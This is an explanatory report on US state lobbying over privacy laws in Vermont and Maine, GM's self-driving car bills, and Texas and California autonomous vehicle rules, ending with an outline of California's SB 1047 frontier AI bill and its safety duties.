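| Limit on collection | What the requested product or service needs | What the disclosed purposes need |
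| Sale of sensitive data | Banned, even with consent | Allowed with consent |
| What counts as a sale | An exchange for money, another benefit or any commercial purpose | An exchange for money or another benefit |
| Main threshold | Data on 25,000 residents, falling to 6,250 in 2027 | Data on 35,000 residents |
| Lower threshold | Half the main one, for companies earning a set share of revenue from selling data | Sensitive data on 3,000 residents, or offering 3,000 residents' data for sale |

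The 2026 law is narrower than H.121 in one way and broader in another. It does not cover a shop with marketing profiles of 10,000 Vermonters, which H.121 would have covered in 2027. But it applies in full to a fertility app with health data on 4,000 Vermonters. Under H.121, that app would have faced only the special rules on health data and minors, unless it relied on selling data for its income.

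PYMNTS's *Vermont Privacy Law Raises Compliance Bar, Starting in 2028* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, calls Vermont's law one of the most expansive privacy laws in the country. The firm points to the law's low thresholds for sensitive data and data sales, comparable only to Connecticut's, and to added duties for companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people. Consumers can ask which third parties bought their data and what a company has inferred about them. Companies must disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, and they may not track people's health data by setting a virtual boundary around a clinic.

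Priestley said the bill "bakes the status quo of mass data collection and abuse into law", and Solove called it hollowed out.

The firm compares the law with other states' laws, counting the companies covered and the duties imposed, and by that measure Vermont's is among the stricter ones. Priestley compares it with the bill the House passed in 2024 and asks whether companies will have to collect less. The statute mostly supports her. It limits collection to what is necessary for the purposes "as disclosed to the consumer", so the weather app could again collect browsing history by mentioning advertising in its notice. Sensitive data gets more protection, because a company needs consent and can use the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, although the company still chooses that purpose.

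"Hollow" is too strong a word for some of the other provisions. The law bans targeted advertising to teenagers and the sale of their data, even with consent. The drafting is odd, though, because the ban applies when a company "has actual knowledge, and willfully disregards" that someone is a teenager, while the parallel rule for younger children uses "or". If the "and" is a mistake, the legislature should correct it before 2028. Otherwise, a company could argue that it must both know a user's age and ignore it before the ban applies.

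The act says outright that the General Assembly has decided not to let consumers sue and that the attorney general's office "will bear the burden" of enforcement. It promises the office more money in later years and says legislators may consider a private right of action if the money does not arrive. Legislators could do that anyway, and the promise of money does not bind a later legislature. The attorney general must also report every December how many violation notices the office has issued and how many led to enforcement action. Those figures will show whether Solove is right to expect weak enforcement. The early figures may look low, because until the end of June 2029 the office must give companies 60 days to correct any violation it considers correctable.

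Scott had asked for a law modeled on Connecticut's, and *More than just maple syrup* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, found S.71 much closer to that model than the bill he vetoed. But Connecticut had strengthened its law in 2025, and Vermont copied the newer version, including its thresholds for sensitive data and its advertising ban for teenagers. The delay left Vermonters without the vetoed bill's right to sue and stricter limit on data collection, but they still got more protection than Scott had proposed in 2024.

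### Maine's competing bills

Maine legislators considered two competing privacy bills in the 2023–24 session. Representative Maggie O'Neil's LD 1977 limited data collection to what a service needs and, as introduced, let people sue over violations. It was based on a model bill from the privacy group EPIC, which worked closely with O'Neil, according to EPIC's *Maine Legislature Fails to Enact Privacy Law* (2024). Senator Lisa Keim's LD 1973 followed the Virginia and Connecticut privacy laws. Zeng and colleagues found that lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter helped with its first draft.

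Zeng and colleagues present the milder bill as a typical industry response to a strong one. But O'Neil introduced her stronger bill partly in response to Keim's milder one, according to StateScoop's *Maine fails to pass ambitious consumer data privacy act*.

Lobbyists followed both closely. They filed 256 reports on O'Neil's bill and 242 on Keim's, Route Fifty's *‘Death by a thousand cuts’* (2024) reported. Zeng and colleagues write that no other bill that session, including the budget, drew as many as O'Neil's. They added up each client's spending in months when it disclosed work on either bill. The State Privacy and Security Coalition and Meta disclosed no other work in those months, but the other totals may include spending on other bills:

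- The State Privacy and Security Coalition spent $44,217, about eleven times what it reported in Connecticut in 2021–22.
- Meta spent $20,400 in the first four months of 2024.
- The Maine Bankers Association spent $10,700, and T-Mobile $10,250.
- The Maine State Chamber of Commerce spent $6,181.

Thirty-five groups sent written testimony on O'Neil's bill before its hearing in October 2023. Kingman argued that the bill would isolate Maine's economy from a template that already covered nearly a quarter of Americans. Other opponents included the outdoor retailer L.L. Bean, Kennebec Savings Bank, credit unions and car dealers.

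Zeng and colleagues call this a "small-business mirage" and say the technology lobby mobilised local firms. Much of the testimony did repeat the same points, which suggests coordination. But L.L. Bean is a large mail-order company that understands the value of targeted advertising without Meta's help, and banks had their own reason to seek an exemption because federal law already regulates their customer data. The similarities in the testimony are therefore weak evidence that anyone was acting on someone else's behalf.

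The Judiciary Committee worked on the bills for more than 30 hours over eight meetings in 2024, according to News From The States' *Maine lawmakers advance what could be one of nation's toughest data privacy*. It then backed O'Neil's bill by 7 to 1 and rejected Keim's. Both bills reached the floor, although Zeng and colleagues write that neither advanced and that the volume of opposition stalled them. The Senate rejected Keim's bill by 18 to 14 on April 16, according to Maine State Senate's *Roll Call 744 LD 1973* (2024), and the House rejected it the next day. O'Neil's bill passed the House but lost in the Senate by 15 to 18, according to Maine State Senate's *Roll Call 752 LD 1977* (2024).

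Privacy advocates were pleased that the milder bill failed. The ACLU of Maine said the bill was "created by and for Big Tech" and would have let companies carry on as before. In Connecticut in 2022, by contrast, Consumer Reports had backed a compromise because it feared something worse. Connecticut has since strengthened its law several times, while Maine still has no comprehensive privacy law.

The same contest resumed in 2025. Representative Rachel Henderson, a Republican, sponsored a bill based on the common state model. It failed in the House 77 to 70, according to Privacy Daily's *Maine Extends Legislative Session Keeps Door Open for Privacy Bill* (2025). The Democratic chairs of the Judiciary Committee, Representative Amy Kuhn and Senator Anne Carney, sponsored LD 1822, which closely followed Maryland's law. LD 1822 left enforcement to the attorney general and gave consumers no right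 to sue, according to the law firm Verrill's *Maine’s House of Representatives Adopts Comprehensive Privacy Act* (2026).

Maine's LD 1822 narrowly failed. The House passed it by 71 to 68 in February 2026 and the Senate followed in March, but Maine requires a further vote in each chamber to enact a bill. The Senate voted for enactment by 18 to 14 on April 6, according to the Maine State Senate's *Roll Call 895 LD 1822* (2026). The last House vote failed by five votes, according to EPIC's *Maine Legislature Fails to Enact Maine Online Data Privacy Act* (2026). Five Democrats switched sides, according to a Bangor Daily News report quoted by LexBlog.

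### Why the results differed

The right to sue explains less about which bills became law than the debate over it suggests. Maryland passed a strong law without it, and Vermont Governor Phil Scott listed it first among his reasons for vetoing H.121. But Maine's second bill failed even though it left out the right to sue. Scott also objected to H.121's definitions and complexity, so he might have vetoed the bill even if it hadn't allowed private lawsuits.

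The governor had the most influence in Vermont. H.121 passed with large majorities, but Governor Scott's opposition stopped it and made Connecticut's law the starting point for the next attempt. Priestley listed veto pressure among the tactics that had weakened the 2026 bill. Maryland's governor signed that state's bill, while Maine's bills never reached the governor.

In Maine in 2024, Keim's rival bill probably hurt the chances of O'Neil's, because senators could vote against O'Neil's bill and still say they supported privacy. They then rejected Keim's bill too, so if the rival bill was a tactic, it did not produce the law that companies preferred. By April 2026 the House had already voted down Henderson's bill, but LD 1822 still failed.

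Opposition from local businesses is the most likely reason for that last defeat. In the spring, company owners said the bill would make it harder to reach customers, according to summaries on the Maine news page *Data privacy*. The margin in February was three votes, so a few worried employers in the right districts could have been enough to defeat the bill, although the five Democrats may have had other reasons.

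The stricter clause on data collection helps explain why these businesses got involved. A private right of action mainly threatens companies that fear being sued, and legislators can exempt small firms from it, as Vermont's nearly did. A limit on collection also affects any shop that buys targeted ads, even one too small for the law to cover, because the platform selling the ads would have less data for targeting. Large technology companies can therefore find allies among retailers in every legislator's district, and removing the right to sue does not end those retailers' opposition.

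## General Motors' self-driving car bill and the companies it would have shut out

Technology companies, banks and retailers mostly lobbied on the same side of state privacy bills, but companies developing self-driving cars fought one another. In 2016 and 2017, General Motors (GM) promoted state bills that explicitly allowed carmakers to run driverless taxi services and could have kept Google and Uber from competing with them.

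### Michigan's SAVE Act

From 2013, Michigan allowed self-driving cars on public roads only for research and testing. By 2016 some people believed the car industry was waiting for a more permissive law, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017). GM helped draft one, according to The Drive's *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*. It became known as the SAVE (Safe Automated Vehicle) Act. GM and Ford testified for it in August 2016, and Toyota, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing company Lyft sent written support, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Legislative Update*. The governor signed it that December.

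The act created "SAVE projects", in which a carmaker offers the public rides in driverless cars that it owns or controls. The carmaker certifies that it meets the law's conditions, notifies the state and chooses where the cars operate. It must insure the cars and accept liability for any incident in which the driving system is at fault. But under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code*, only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" may take part in a SAVE project.

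A manufacturer, in the act's basic definition, is a company that has made and distributed cars in the United States, certified that they meet federal safety standards and filed its details with the federal road safety regulator. GM qualified. Google and Uber did not, because they developed driving systems and put them in cars that other companies had built. The first version of the bills "read like it was written by or for an auto manufacturer", said Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing*. (CIS is Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.)

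After complaints from Google's project, soon renamed Waymo, legislators added two ways in. Both appear in the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 995* (2016):

- A technology company counts as a manufacturer if it has made automated vehicles in the United States that meet federal standards, tested them for at least a million miles on public roads and obtained $10 million of insurance.
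- A driverless taxi network can use cars "supplied or controlled by" a manufacturer, even if another company runs the network.

The second route suited Waymo, which had a partnership with Chrysler. The first route was less certain to help, because Waymo installed its system in Chrysler's cars and the act has a separate term, "upfitter", for a company that converts a car after another company has manufactured it.

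Smith called the revised bills "collectively, a mess". Writing for Stanford CIS (2016) that September, he noted that two central definitions were circular. A network was a service that connected passengers to cars in a "participating fleet", while a participating fleet could consist of cars operating in a network. He thought the text might let any company run driverless taxis, or might require companies to work with a carmaker or at least buy its cars. The final act kept the circular definitions, and Smith wrote in Stanford CIS's *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* that its language was "so unclear that I can't even say what it actually does".

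*Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, by the law firm Miller Canfield, gives a milder interpretation of the act. It says a company outside the definition could arguably still run a driverless taxi service, but cities could regulate that service and charge it fees, which they could not do to a carmaker's service.

### Copies in six states

GM then promoted the bill in other states. Versions without Michigan's compromise appeared in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee in early 2017, as Lowy (2017) reported in the Associated Press article *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*. *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017) also lists Oregon. Smith thought Georgia's version was better drafted. In *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia* (2017), he called it a "thoughtful effort" to work out how the state's existing laws applied to self-driving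 cars.

| State | Bill | Wording or sponsor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HB 248 | Made the manufacturer the car's only legal driver |
| Illinois | HB 2747 | Sponsor said GM had sought him out |
| Maryland | SB 902 | Sponsor hoped GM would expand a factory near Baltimore |
| Massachusetts | SD 1470 | Required a manufacturer to have distributed cars as well as made them |
| Oregon | HB 3119 | Defined manufacturers more broadly than the other bills |
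| Tennessee | HB 381 | Had the same distribution requirement; Senate sponsor wanted a compromise |

None of the six had become law by April 4, 2017, when Michigan was still the only state with a version of the act.

GM's lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied that the company was behind the copies, telling Lowy, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." But several legislators said that GM's lobbyists had asked them to introduce the bills, and they had little reason to make this up. Maryland's Senator William Ferguson said the lobbyists had told him GM would look more favorably on expanding in the state if it had a suitable law, though he later clarified that they had made no explicit promise. GM had also given several sponsors between $2,000 and $3,500 each, but donations that small are weak evidence of why anyone sponsored a bill, and the prospect of factory jobs was probably more persuasive.

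Other legislators refused. Colorado Representative Faith Winter said she and her colleagues "didn't want to pick winners and losers". In Arizona, the governor's staff and legislators met GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and other companies to discuss the proposal. Senator Bob Worsley, a Republican who chaired the Senate transportation committee, said GM was the only company to support it.

The organized opposition came from the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, whose members were Ford, Lyft, Uber, Volvo and Waymo. It said the bills copied from Michigan's would "favor one company" and keep technology firms from testing or deploying fully self-driving cars. Ford and Lyft had supported the Michigan bills the previous summer. Audi and its parent company, Volkswagen, had a different concern, because the bills covered fully driverless cars and Audi was about to sell a car that still needed a driver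 ready to take over.

### GM's safety argument

Lightsey defended the limit on safety grounds. He said public acceptance would be critical and one company's unsafe cars could damage confidence in the technology. He also argued that companies running driverless cars should have the experience to protect the public, which GM had gained from decades of making cars. Smith's comments on Michigan gave this argument some support. He noted that carmaking had mostly been limited to large companies with the resources and incentives to be safe, while self-driving technology might let someone start in a garage.

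Lange and colleagues called the safety argument a pretext. They cited eleven companies' reports to California for 2016, which showed that technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more test miles than carmakers and that their test drivers had taken control less often. These figures depend on where each company tested, so they don't prove that Waymo's cars were safer than GM's, but they do show that experience building cars was a poor substitute for experience developing self-driving technology.

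Michigan's compromise also weakens GM's argument. It required a technology company to complete a million test miles to count as a manufacturer, while an established carmaker needed none. Requiring the same testing and insurance from everyone would have dealt with the risk from inexperienced companies without favoring those that already built cars.

Two other charges in *The SAVe Act* are less convincing. Lange and colleagues wrote that versions of the bill protected carmakers, but not their competitors, from lawsuits over modifications that others had made. They cited Michigan's act, but it protects makers of driving systems too. They also wrote that the required crash-notification technology seemed tailored to services such as GM's OnStar, but Michigan's definition covers any service that combines wireless communication with a vehicle's location to help emergency crews.

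Four antitrust lawyers at the firm WilmerHale wrote the article. They named no client in the dispute and stated in a disclaimer only that their opinions were not necessarily those of the firm or its clients, so readers cannot tell from the article whether one of GM's rivals was paying the firm at the time.

### Agreement on keeping cities out

GM and its rivals agreed that cities should not regulate self-driving cars. Michigan's act barred local governments from imposing a fee, registration, franchise (a city's permission for a business to operate on its streets, often in return for payment) or regulation on driverless taxi networks until the end of 2022. When the ban was about to expire, GM, Ford and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, to which Waymo and Uber belong, all supported extending it to the end of 2027, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Extend Sunset on Prohibition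 Against Imposing Local Fee or Regulation* (2022). The House passed the extension 106 to 2 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2022 House Bill 6369 / Public Act 232* (2022).

The association's Katie Marshall said that companies might otherwise face a "patchwork of local regulation", the Michigan news service MIRS reported. This argument is stronger for taxis than for privacy, because a single ride can cross several city boundaries, but it is a weaker reason to ban fees. The House Fiscal Agency noted that cities might have to pay for facilities such as stops and could not recover the cost by charging the networks.

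Texas went further in 2017, with a ban that had no expiry date. As filed, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) was a cautious measure on testing that required a company to notify state agencies, carry $10 million of insurance and put a sign on the back of each car. The final law dropped all three requirements and allowed general use, with or without a person in the car, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205 bill analysis* (2017). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) later tightened the rules.

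| | Bill as filed in March 2017 | Law passed in 2017 | Law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Research and testing | General use | General use |
| State permission | None, but advance notice | None | Required for commercial use without a driver |
| Insurance | $10 million | Same as for other cars | Same as for similar vehicles |
| Rules by state agencies | Not restricted | Banned | Allowed if they do not discriminate against self-driving vehicles |
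| Rules by cities | Banned | Banned | Banned |

None of these versions limited driverless fleets to carmakers. At the Senate hearing in April 2017, GM testified for the bill, while Waymo and the Self-Driving Coalition testified without taking a side, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2017). By the House hearing, both GM and Waymo supported it and no witness opposed it. Dealers' Choice (2017), a magazine for Texas car dealers, wrote that carmakers, mobility providers and technology companies had "joined together" to push the bill. A floor amendment also benefited dealers by limiting the ban on state and local rules to the operation of the cars, so the state could still enforce the laws that protect dealerships.

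Companies can therefore disagree about who may enter a market, fail to pass a bill on that question, and still win the terms they all want. Waymo and Uber had a reason to fight GM's limit, and legislators heard from both sides. The ban on city rules hurt no company in the industry, so its most likely opponents were cities and safety groups. In Texas, however, the city of Arlington registered in support of the bill.

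It is harder to say how much the companies' unity mattered in Texas, because the bill banned city rules from the start and Texas legislators have been willing to restrict cities on many other subjects. The state has a much broader law against local ordinances, sometimes called the "Death Star" law. The Texas Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it in November 2026 (Ardary 2026, *Texas Supreme Court declines to hear cities' 'Death Star' law challenge*). Some House Republicans want to let the attorney general seek financial penalties against cities (Fechter 2026, *Some Texas lawmakers want to beef up the 'Death Star' law*).

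### State permits and what Texas cities can still do

Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed state authorization to carry passengers or goods in Texas without a human driver. Authorization is easy to get. The company declares that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, stop safely if the system fails and meet a few other conditions, and gives the state a plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must approve it. Authorization is free and does not expire, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

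GM's attempt to limit the market had little effect in Texas. In the state's first registrations, Waymo had 577 vehicles and Tesla 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists six companies testing, mapping or operating in the city, and GM is not one of them.

Austin cannot regulate these companies, but it collects incident reports, publishes them unverified on a dashboard, and passes safety concerns to the operators. Its emergency crews have trained to handle Tesla's Cybercab, as Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*. Houston has no such dashboard, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 2025 law also requires self-driving commercial vehicles,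 such as heavy trucks, to follow local rules on commercial vehicles. A city's ordinary truck rules therefore probably still apply to them, but a rule aimed only at driverless trucks would be invalid.

Local police can enforce traffic laws, so an officer can ticket the company if its driverless taxi goes the wrong way down a Houston street. But the city cannot suspend the service or require a permit. Anyone can complain to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it is unlikely to act unless the driving has caused or could cause serious bodily injury or death. Even then, the department must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the department suspends the company's authorization and the company requests a hearing, the company automatically gets its authorization back unless the hearing takes place within 60 days of the department's final decision.

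## Driverless trucks and robotaxis: unions, vetoes and agency rules

The Michigan and Texas legislatures wrote permissive laws for self-driving vehicles, while California's legislature left most decisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A 2012 statute required the DMV to regulate their testing and commercial use. The DMV has let companies test cars with nobody inside since 2018, and it later began issuing permits for commercial service. But it banned self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, because heavier vehicles do more damage in a crash. Companies developing self-driving trucks therefore needed the DMV to change its rules but did not need a new law.

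### AB 316 and the first veto

The DMV held a public workshop on lifting the truck ban on January 27, 2023. The day before, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, introduced AB 316. The bill would have required every heavy self-driving vehicle on public roads to carry a trained human operator qualified to drive that type of vehicle. It would have covered delivery vans as well as the largest trucks, Fortune (2023) reported.

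The Teamsters union and the California Labor Federation led the campaign for the bill. According to *AB 316* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's staff analysis of the bill, the federation argued that emergency crews could move a stalled robotaxi but not an 80,000-pound truck, and that a truck braking suddenly on a freeway could cause a mass-casualty crash. It also warned that hackers could use trucks as weapons.

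The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked legislators to trust the regulator. They said the 2012 law had given safety decisions to experts at the DMV and the highway patrol, who were about to consider rules for trucks. They called the bill a "one-size-fits all technology ban".

The committee's staff had doubts about the regulator, the DMV. They wrote that it had never suspended or revoked a commercial permit because of how the cars drove, even after cars had blocked traffic for hours, and that it had often expanded a company's permissions within weeks of such incidents.

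Both sides also argued about jobs. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the labor federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California. A study for the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill, predicted that self-driving trucks would add at least $6.5 billion to the state's economy and create 2,400 jobs. It also said full adoption could put the jobs of about 461,000 long-distance drivers at risk, but it expected layoffs to be slow and assumed that drivers could move to short-distance work. Other researchers had found that 40% of the long-distance drivers they interviewed lived in rural areas, which could make that move difficult. None of these figures is a forecast of how many drivers would lose their jobs by a particular date.

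The Assembly passed AB 316 by 69 to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 22, 2023. In the Office of the Governor's *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called the bill "unnecessary" because existing law gave the DMV enough authority to regulate heavy vehicles. Newsom also told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to reduce the effect on jobs.

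California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and both votes on the bill had been well above that. They never held an override vote, and the deadline passed in March 2024. Legislators risk little by voting for a bill that the governor may veto, so the margins probably overstate how hard they were willing to fight for it.

After the veto, the California DMV's rules still kept heavy self-driving trucks off public roads, even with a human safety driver aboard, although FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reported that the trucks simply had to carry safety drivers. The veto left the DMV free to allow the trucks later without the legislature's approval.

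404 Media's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*, a report by the news outlet The Lever, found that self-driving vehicle interests had spent at least $250,000 on lobbying and bought dinner for two of Newsom's senior aides. That shows access, but it is weak evidence that lobbying changed the governor's mind. Newsom's stated reason closely matched the industry's main argument, though a governor has his own reasons to want an agency he controls to make the decision.

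### AB 2286 and the second veto

Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, a nearly identical bill. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) sets out how a company could eventually have removed the driver:

1. The DMV would report on the trucks' safety and their effect on jobs by 2030, or five years after testing began.
2. The legislature would hold a hearing on the report.
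3. At least a year later, the DMV could issue permits for commercial use without a driver, but only if the legislature and the governor had expressly authorized it.

The last step mattered most to the companies because even a favorable report would not have ended the requirement for a driver, and opponents could have kept it indefinitely by blocking a new law.

By then, the unions had a stronger case against the DMV. A robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had driven over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks later, after discovering that the company had shown officials only part of the video. Supporters of the bill could argue that the agency had relied too much on what a company chose to tell it. Opponents could reply that the DMV had now used the powers Newsom described. The League of California Cities supported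 the bill.

In committee, the industry's coalition argued that the DMV had not yet published draft rules for trucks and that legislators should let it finish. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 3 and the Assembly gave final approval 70 to 1, according to the trucking magazine Land Line.

The DMV had draft rules by the time the bill reached Newsom, and Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, cited them as a reason for his second veto, on September 27. He noted that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of heavy self-driving vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which were "unfortunately not accepted". The message does not describe the amendments, so it is hard to judge whether the unions turned down a reasonable compromise.

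### What the safety evidence covers

Most of the evidence in these debates came from cars. San Francisco officials recorded 92 incidents over seven months, and in many of them robotaxis blocked traffic or emergency vehicles. The city learned of the incidents largely through emergency calls and social media, so it probably missed many others. The count shows that robotaxis caused problems on busy streets, but it doesn't compare them with human drivers and provides little evidence about trucks on freeways.

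The industry's figures have a similar gap. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, Farrah cited the insurer Swiss Re's analysis of 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo cars, which found no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. He also cited Waymo's own review of 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. These are strong results for Waymo's passenger cars in the places where they operated, but they do not show that another company's 80,000-pound driverless truck is safer than one driven by a person.

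Both committee analyses quoted a report by the research organization RAND warning that it could take decades to establish whether self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers. Americans had about one road death per 100 million miles in 2013, and self-driving vehicles had driven far less than that. Farrah said his association's members had driven more than 145 million miles by May 2025, but a total that combines different companies and vehicles cannot establish the safety of any one of them.

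The crash data on trucks partly supports each side. In 63% of fatal crashes involving large trucks, the critical event before the crash was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object being in the truck's lane or entering it. A computer that brakes faster than a human might prevent some of these crashes. But automatic emergency braking does the same with a driver still in the cab, and the committee's staff cited a federal study in which it reduced crashes by 49%.

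At an Assembly hearing in June 2026, Berkeley engineering professor Moura warned against comparing trucks and robotaxis by crashes per mile (Moura 2026, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). Trucks cover long distances quickly and crash less often, but their crashes do more harm. A truck stopped in a freeway lane is also far more dangerous than a taxi stopped on a city street. Moura recommended watching for signs of trouble, such as hard braking and system failures, before crashes accumulate.

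### The DMV's 2026 rules

The California DMV revised its draft rules three times, in April 2025, December 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. The final rules were approved on April 28, 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later.

California now requires a truck company to complete two stages of testing before it can apply for commercial use, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. The company must drive at least 500,000 miles with a safety driver on board, then at least another 500,000 without one. For cars, each stage is 50,000 miles. At least 200,000 of a truck company's million miles must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

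A million miles is a substantial test of the trucks' reliability, but it is too short to show whether they will kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the 2013 rate for all vehicles, human drivers would cause about one death every 100 million miles, so a truck could be several times more dangerous and still complete a million miles without a fatal crash.

The company must also submit a safety case, a document explaining how the vehicle works, with evidence on at least 14 subjects. The DMV evaluates it and may hire outside experts. Before allowing commercial use, the DMV must give public notice and find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. California officials therefore have much more discretion than those in Texas, who must approve any complete application.

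The rules gave the unions some of what AB 2286 sought, but not control over when the driver could leave:

| Issue | AB 2286 | DMV rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the truck | Always, until a new law allowed otherwise | During the first stage of testing |
| Who approves commercial use without a driver | Legislature and governor, then the DMV | DMV |
| Evidence required first | State report on safety and jobs | Company's safety case and a million test miles |
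| Data from companies | Collisions and cases where the system switched off | Collisions, system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven |

The rules' data requirements go further than the bill's. The rules also let police issue a notice to the company when its vehicle breaks a traffic law. This procedure began on July 1, 2026, and gives the company 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can order self-driving vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or routes without revoking its permit. Heavy passenger vehicles remain mostly banned, although public agencies and universities may run small self-driving buses.

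The companies appear to have gained access to more roads during the revisions. Newsom had described the 2024 draft as limiting heavy vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, the first testing permits exclude only roads with limits of 25 or below, and a truck may use even those on a direct route between destinations.

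### The Teamsters' lawsuit and the next governor

The Teamsters sued the DMV on August 5, 2026. Days later, the agency issued its first heavy-vehicle permits to Aurora and Kodiak. Kodiak then began running a few trucks with safety drivers, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

The suit mainly challenges the procedure behind the rules. Teamsters California (2026) said the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a shorter process meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. The union also called the DMV's estimate of no job losses outrageous. According to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, the union argues in its suit that the rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed drivers and threaten a similar number of self-employed drivers.

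The word "eventually" weakens that point, because the legal test concerns the first year and companies must begin with drivers in their trucks. The Teamsters have a better argument for repealing the rules, which relies on the economic benefits of self-driving trucks. According to Missoula Current, the union says that truck companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians in California, and that the DMV ignored this spending.

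If the court agrees, the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again. But repeal would presumably bring back the old ban in the meantime, and delay would help the union more now than in 2023 because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the November election to succeed him, according to LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026). The Teamsters say he promised to reverse the heavy-vehicle rules if elected. In March he wrote publicly, but less specifically, that "Trucks still need drivers."

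Becerra could have the DMV rewrite its rules, though the last set took more than a year and a half to go from draft to approval. He could also sign a bill like AB 2286, which the legislature has passed twice by wide margins. The companies' position in California therefore depends heavily on who is governor. They needed Newsom to veto two bills and his DMV to write permissive rules.

### Robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts

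Robotaxi companies are in a weaker position in New York and Massachusetts because they need new law before they can carry passengers without a driver, so opponents can block them without passing a bill or securing a veto. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing limited commercial service outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

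Existing law therefore determines who benefits when no bill passes. A veto of new restrictions helps the companies where driverless vehicles are already legal or an agency can legalize them, but inaction helps their opponents where only the legislature can do so. California's unions won every floor vote on AB 316 and AB 2286, but the governor vetoed both bills. In New York, robotaxi companies had the governor's support, but their proposal failed without a floor vote.

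In 2025, Boston city councilors responded to Waymo's preparations for a robotaxi service by proposing to require a human operator in self-driving vehicles. The Teamsters opposed the company there too. The proposal would have given the union extra protection, since even without it Waymo would have needed a change in state law to remove the driver.

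## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 signed

On September 29, 2024, two days after rejecting the second driverless-truck bill, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. AI companies disagreed with each other about SB 1047. Anthropic asked for detailed changes to it and got about half of them in 2024 and most of the rest in SB 53.

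### What SB 1047 required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a new version of such a model if the fine-tuning (further training) that produced it cost more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had used.

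The bill was about "critical harms", which it defined as

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

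Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the company had to protect the model from theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
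3. Every year, it had to hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior executive. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

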